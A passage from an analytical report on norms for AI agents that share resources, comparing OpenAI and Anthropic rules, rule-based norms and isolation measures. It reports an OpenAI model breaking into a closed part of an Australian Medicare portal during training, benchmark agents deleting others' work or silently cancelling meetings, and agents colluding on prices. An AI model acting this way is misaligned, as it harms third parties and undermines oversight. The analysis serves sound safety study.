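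| Side effects | Weighed: keep them small and, if possible, reversible (2025). Users can override this rule (2026) | Weighed: the right balance between autonomy and oversight "varies dramatically across scenarios" |
| People other than the user | Weighed: prefer methods that are "minimally disruptive", including to non-users (2025) | Weighed: avoid carrying one department's confidential information to another |
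| Other AI systems | Firm: sub-agents must keep to the same scope (2025), and an agent may not get round a restriction by delegating (2026) | A security matter: attackers may exploit weaknesses in sub-agents |

OpenAI's rule about scope is the closest of these to a side constraint. Before a long task, the agent and its user settle what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. If B's job won't fit on the disk, B has to report this and request a wider scope, even if it is sure its user would agree. The agent may not hack, deceive or acquire resources unless its instructions explicitly authorise this. Every scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new one.

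But the scope is an agreement between an agent and its own user. Suppose B's user agrees that B may delete old files to make room. B stays within its scope when it deletes A's results, even though A's user never agreed. Singh would call for consent from the person the action may harm. OpenAI's root-level rules against breaking the law and causing physical harm limit what a user can authorise, but much of the disruption an agent can cause on a shared machine is legal.

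The rule on side effects was at root level in 2025, although it mostly relies on the agent's judgment. Before taking a step it can't undo, the agent should try to limit possible damage, for instance by making a backup or doing a trial run. Weld and Etzioni's planner similarly copied a file to tape before deleting it, but it treated the backup as a constraint rather than a matter of judgment.

Mowshowitz reports that in October 2026 OpenAI moved this rule down to user level, so that a user can explicitly override it. He regrets the change, but mentions an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. That seems largely right, because users already helped decide which side effects were acceptable. It is still odd that one person can waive a rule that partly protects someone else. The new version does give other people some protection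 under the heading of care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI also barred its models from acting as enforcers of law or morality. Under this rule, an agent would not be allowed to wipe one user's directory to stop five other agents from wiping five more directories. It should keep its own actions within bounds and leave the other agents to their users, which is close to Nozick's view.

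These rules treat other AI systems as helpers to control or as possible sources of bad instructions. Tool output carries no authority by default, so B need not obey a message from program A that arrives as tool output. The rule about disruption protects A only to the extent that people depend on its work.

Anthropic relies more on asking the user for permission. Claude Code can read files in its starting directory without approval, but needs approval to change anything. To explain why, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "organize my files" and finds that it has deleted apparent duplicates and rebuilt the whole folder structure. Users can also give the agent lasting permission for routine tasks. The agents in ClashBench ran without an approval step, so the results apply to users who have switched this protection off.

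OpenAI warns that users who must confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything. Singh worried about agents that ask too often for the same reason. Asking B's user for approval also helps A's user only if B's user can tell that the files belong to someone else.

### Rules in words and rules in code

Designers of older multi-agent systems wrote rules for programs to read. A social law could forbid the action "delete file f" under the condition "this agent does not own f". Software can check every command against such a rule before running the command, and the check will give the same result each time for the same inputs. If the result is wrong, a programmer can find the faulty condition and change it.

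*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes rule-based systems as a "glass box" whose reasoning developers can trace step by step. But these systems are brittle because they fail when a case falls outside the rules, and experts have to supply the rules by hand, which is slow. Bădică and colleagues are discussing knowledge in general, but the same holds for norms. The law against deletion doesn't stop B from overwriting A's files with zeros, or from moving them to a folder that A can't open. A designer could add rules for both cases and still miss others.

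An instruction to be minimally disruptive covers all of these actions, as well as taking the family car or another team's meeting room, without anyone having to list them. But the agent has to decide what counts as disruption, and it may decide badly, like the ClashBench agent that deleted a lock still in use. Compliance is also harder to check, which is why Xie and colleagues needed a language model to judge whether interference was deliberate.

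Language models also lack a reliable way to learn a single new rule, whereas a programmer can add one to a rule base and it stays until someone removes it. Bădică and colleagues point out that a fact in a prompt affects only the current session, while further training is expensive and alters the whole model. An administrator who writes "leave other people's jobs alone" in a prompt therefore adds an instruction without changing the habits the model learned in training. This may partly explain why ClashBench's protective instruction reduced successful preemption by only about six percentage points.

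Developers try to narrow the range of interpretations with worked examples. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples in OpenAI's document, several considerations support the same answer, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do when considerations conflict. The shared disk case involves such a conflict, because B can't serve its user promptly without harming A's user.

OpenAI has proposed a mixture of the two styles. The 2025 version recommends recording each scope in a form with separate fields for the permitted tools, any limits on those tools, the deadline and the maximum cost, plus a space for free text. A platform could check the deadline and cost automatically. It could also check a limit such as "write only to this directory", if someone had entered it. "Don't get in the way of other people's work" would have to go in the free text for the agent to interpret.

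### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that this happened during internal training and evaluation, so no customer had asked for the work. The model went to the statistics service of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where anyone can download aggregate figures without an account.

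On June 18 the model discovered that it could get the server to run commands by sending them through the page for requesting public reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. It reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the government says that the areas it entered were not public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it had also written files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that allegation in late September, and OpenAI's published account did not confirm it, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). The government and OpenAI both said there was no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

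OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs. It emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible, on September 10, 84 days after the access and nearly four weeks after discovering it. The agency read the email the next day, told the national cyber-intelligence agency on September 15 and first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish investigating before notifying the agency, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

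The portal was one of four Australian government systems that an OpenAI model reached that June, and the company later disclosed a sixth site. OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force (The Queenslander, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee on October 6. He told the inquiry about new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

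Whether this was interference depends on what we protect. No one is known to have lost files or money, and the statistics service apparently went on working, so there was little or no interference if we measure damage to others' goals. Critch's measure of infiltration would probably not count the episode either, because the model's instructions entered through a channel that the server kept open for requests. A rule based on entitlement gives the clearest answer, which is that the model interfered, because the owner had opened only one part of the system to the public and the model entered a part that was closed.

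Kwon told the committee that the models had acted "in ways they were not directed to". OpenAI wrote in its post that they were not authorised to act as they did. A developer can direct a model to enter a server, but the authorisation has to come from the server's owner. It would have been no better for Services Australia if OpenAI had directed the model to break in.

OpenAI's 2025 document already prohibited hacking without explicit authorisation and required models to treat their side effects as real, even when they seem to be in a simulation, training or evaluation. The second rule remains at root level in the 2026 version. OpenAI also warned in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully follow the document, and a model still in training may follow it less closely. The breach therefore shows that the written rule didn't protect Services Australia, but it is weak evidence of how well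 OpenAI's finished products follow it.

### What incident reports can establish

OpenAI found the June Medicare access after a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, led it to review earlier runs. Without the July incident, the access might have stayed unknown for longer, since Australia learned of it from OpenAI's email. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was strengthening safeguards for its most advanced models because of their growing ability to attack computer systems.

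In the June Medicare case, a model with an ordinary research task, and apparently no instruction to attack anything, broke into a government server. Although it took place in training and evaluation, this one well-documented case is strong evidence that agents can take other people's resources outside tests designed to tempt them.

We can't estimate how often this happens from incident reports, because they don't include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Six sites reached in a thousand comparable runs of OpenAI's models would be a rate of 0.6%, while six in a million would be 0.0006%. Both rates are consistent with the reports, but a designer would respond very differently to each.

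The number of known cases also depends on who searches and how thoroughly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that Anthropic told the same hearing it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. This is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, but the two companies' models may have visited Australian sites at very different rates, and each company conducted its own search. Bot Mutiny has also reported that OpenAI puts the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at over $500,000 a day. A company that spent less on review would probably find fewer incidents and look safer.

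Selection also affects which kinds of harm become public, so the most common kinds of interference could easily be the least reported. A break-in at a health agency makes the news. If an agent cancels a colleague's recurring meeting and says nothing about it, as one did in ClashBench, the colleague may never learn why they lost the room.

### Isolation instead of self-restraint

Technical isolation takes the decision away from the agent. B can't delete A's files if the operating system refuses the command, whatever B has concluded about the importance of its own job. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey from July 2026, argue that agents are safer when the system's structure enforces its boundaries than when prompts alone describe them. They distinguish five:

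- Between user and agent: what a user types remains a request and doesn't rewrite the agent's standing instructions.
- Between agent and tool: the agent treats a tool's output as information, not as an order.
- Between agent and execution: the system can check, delay or block a decision before it takes effect.
- Between agents: a message from one agent doesn't control another.
- Between system and environment: outside content can't take over the system as a whole.

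Most of the work they review concerns attackers who try to take control of an agent. In the disk example, nobody has attacked B, which is doing its job. The boundary between agent and execution matters most here, because a check there works the same whether B is under attack or just careless. But the check has to follow whole sequences of actions because, as Jing and colleagues observe, a single tool call may look harmless when the full series is unsafe. For example, B could copy A's files to a temporary folder, delete the originals as duplicates, and then clear the temporary folder as routine maintenance.

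Administrators of shared computers have long used measures of this kind. The table applies five of them to the disk.

| Measure | What it does on the shared disk | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership records | Every file carries the name and contact details of A's user | B can read the name and delete the file anyway |
| Least privilege | B gets only the permissions its job needs, which don't include changing A's directory | B can still fill the free space |
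| Quotas | A can't store more than 40 GB, nor B more than 60 GB | Space stays empty when its holder doesn't need it |
| Separate workspaces | A and B each have a disk of their own | The disks cost more, and agents that need the same file still have to share it |
| Handover procedure | A gets notice and time to save its work before B takes the space | Someone has to decide when A must give way |

A quota would have prevented the original conflict, because B's job would have fitted if the system had held A to its allotted 40 GB. A would have had to move or delete 20 GB of old results much earlier, when its user could choose which ones.

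Ownership records are the weakest of the five on their own, but the others rely on them. A permission system needs a record of who owns each directory, and a handover needs someone to notify. These records may be the hardest part to get right on cloud systems, where it is often unclear who owns a resource.

The best direct evidence for isolation comes from the GPU queue that Cassel and colleagues studied, where the scheduler's permissions blocked every attempt to tamper with jobs. In ClashBench, where agents had permission to stop the incumbent task, most of the preemption continued despite an instruction to protect existing work. The contrast is very large, although the two tests used different tasks and models and so aren't directly comparable. Isolation also works for agents from any company, including badly trained agents.

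Isolation works only while the barriers hold. The Medicare portal had a barrier between its public and closed parts, and the model found a way through. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. It has since restricted internet access and now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. The better an agent is at finding security flaws, the more others depend on its willingness to leave those flaws alone. The most capable agents therefore still need self-restraint, since they could do the most damage without it.

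### Calendars, markets and attention

Some resources are useful only because many agents can change them. A clinic's calendar has to accept bookings from every patient's assistant, so any assistant with permission to book a slot can take the last one. Giving each assistant a private calendar would remove the conflict, but the clinic could no longer make appointments.

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) suggest that a platform could use caps or priority queues if agents for well-resourced users kept monopolising scarce resources such as appointment slots and bidding opportunities. With twenty slots and ten patients, for instance, a cap of two per patient leaves room for everybody, but it treats an urgent case like a routine one. A priority queue can put the urgent case first, but someone has to decide what counts as urgent and check that assistants aren't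 exaggerating. Both measures are closer to social laws than to isolation, because the agents still affect each other and the rules determine which effects are acceptable.

In a market, agents affect each other even if none touches another's property. If agent B buys the last cheap ticket for its user, agent A's user pays more. By Mill's standard, A's user has no complaint if B competed fairly, and a rule protecting her from the higher price would prevent B from buying the ticket. Collusion is more serious. Lee and colleagues cite research in which language-model agents divided up a market and colluded tacitly, without instructions to do so. Permissions would not have stopped this, because each agent was allowed to choose its own prices and customers.

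People's attention is even harder to divide among agents, because no administrator allocates it. If twenty agents may each send a manager three questions a day, the manager can get sixty questions without any agent exceeding its quota. Hooker and Kim's principle of joint autonomy describes this problem, but an agent can't detect it without knowing what the others have sent. Lee and colleagues warn of a similar problem in communication between agents: a turn-taking rule that works for a few agents may fail with many, because agents learn to flood the channel to get in first.

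A company can limit the total number of messages that reach its manager because it controls her inbox, but no one has equivalent control over the open internet. Lee and colleagues say that agents interact there through improvised channels, with no shared rules or way to settle disputes. OpenAI's model encountered the Medicare portal under roughly these conditions, and OpenAI emailed its report of the incident to an inbox that the agency checked once a day.
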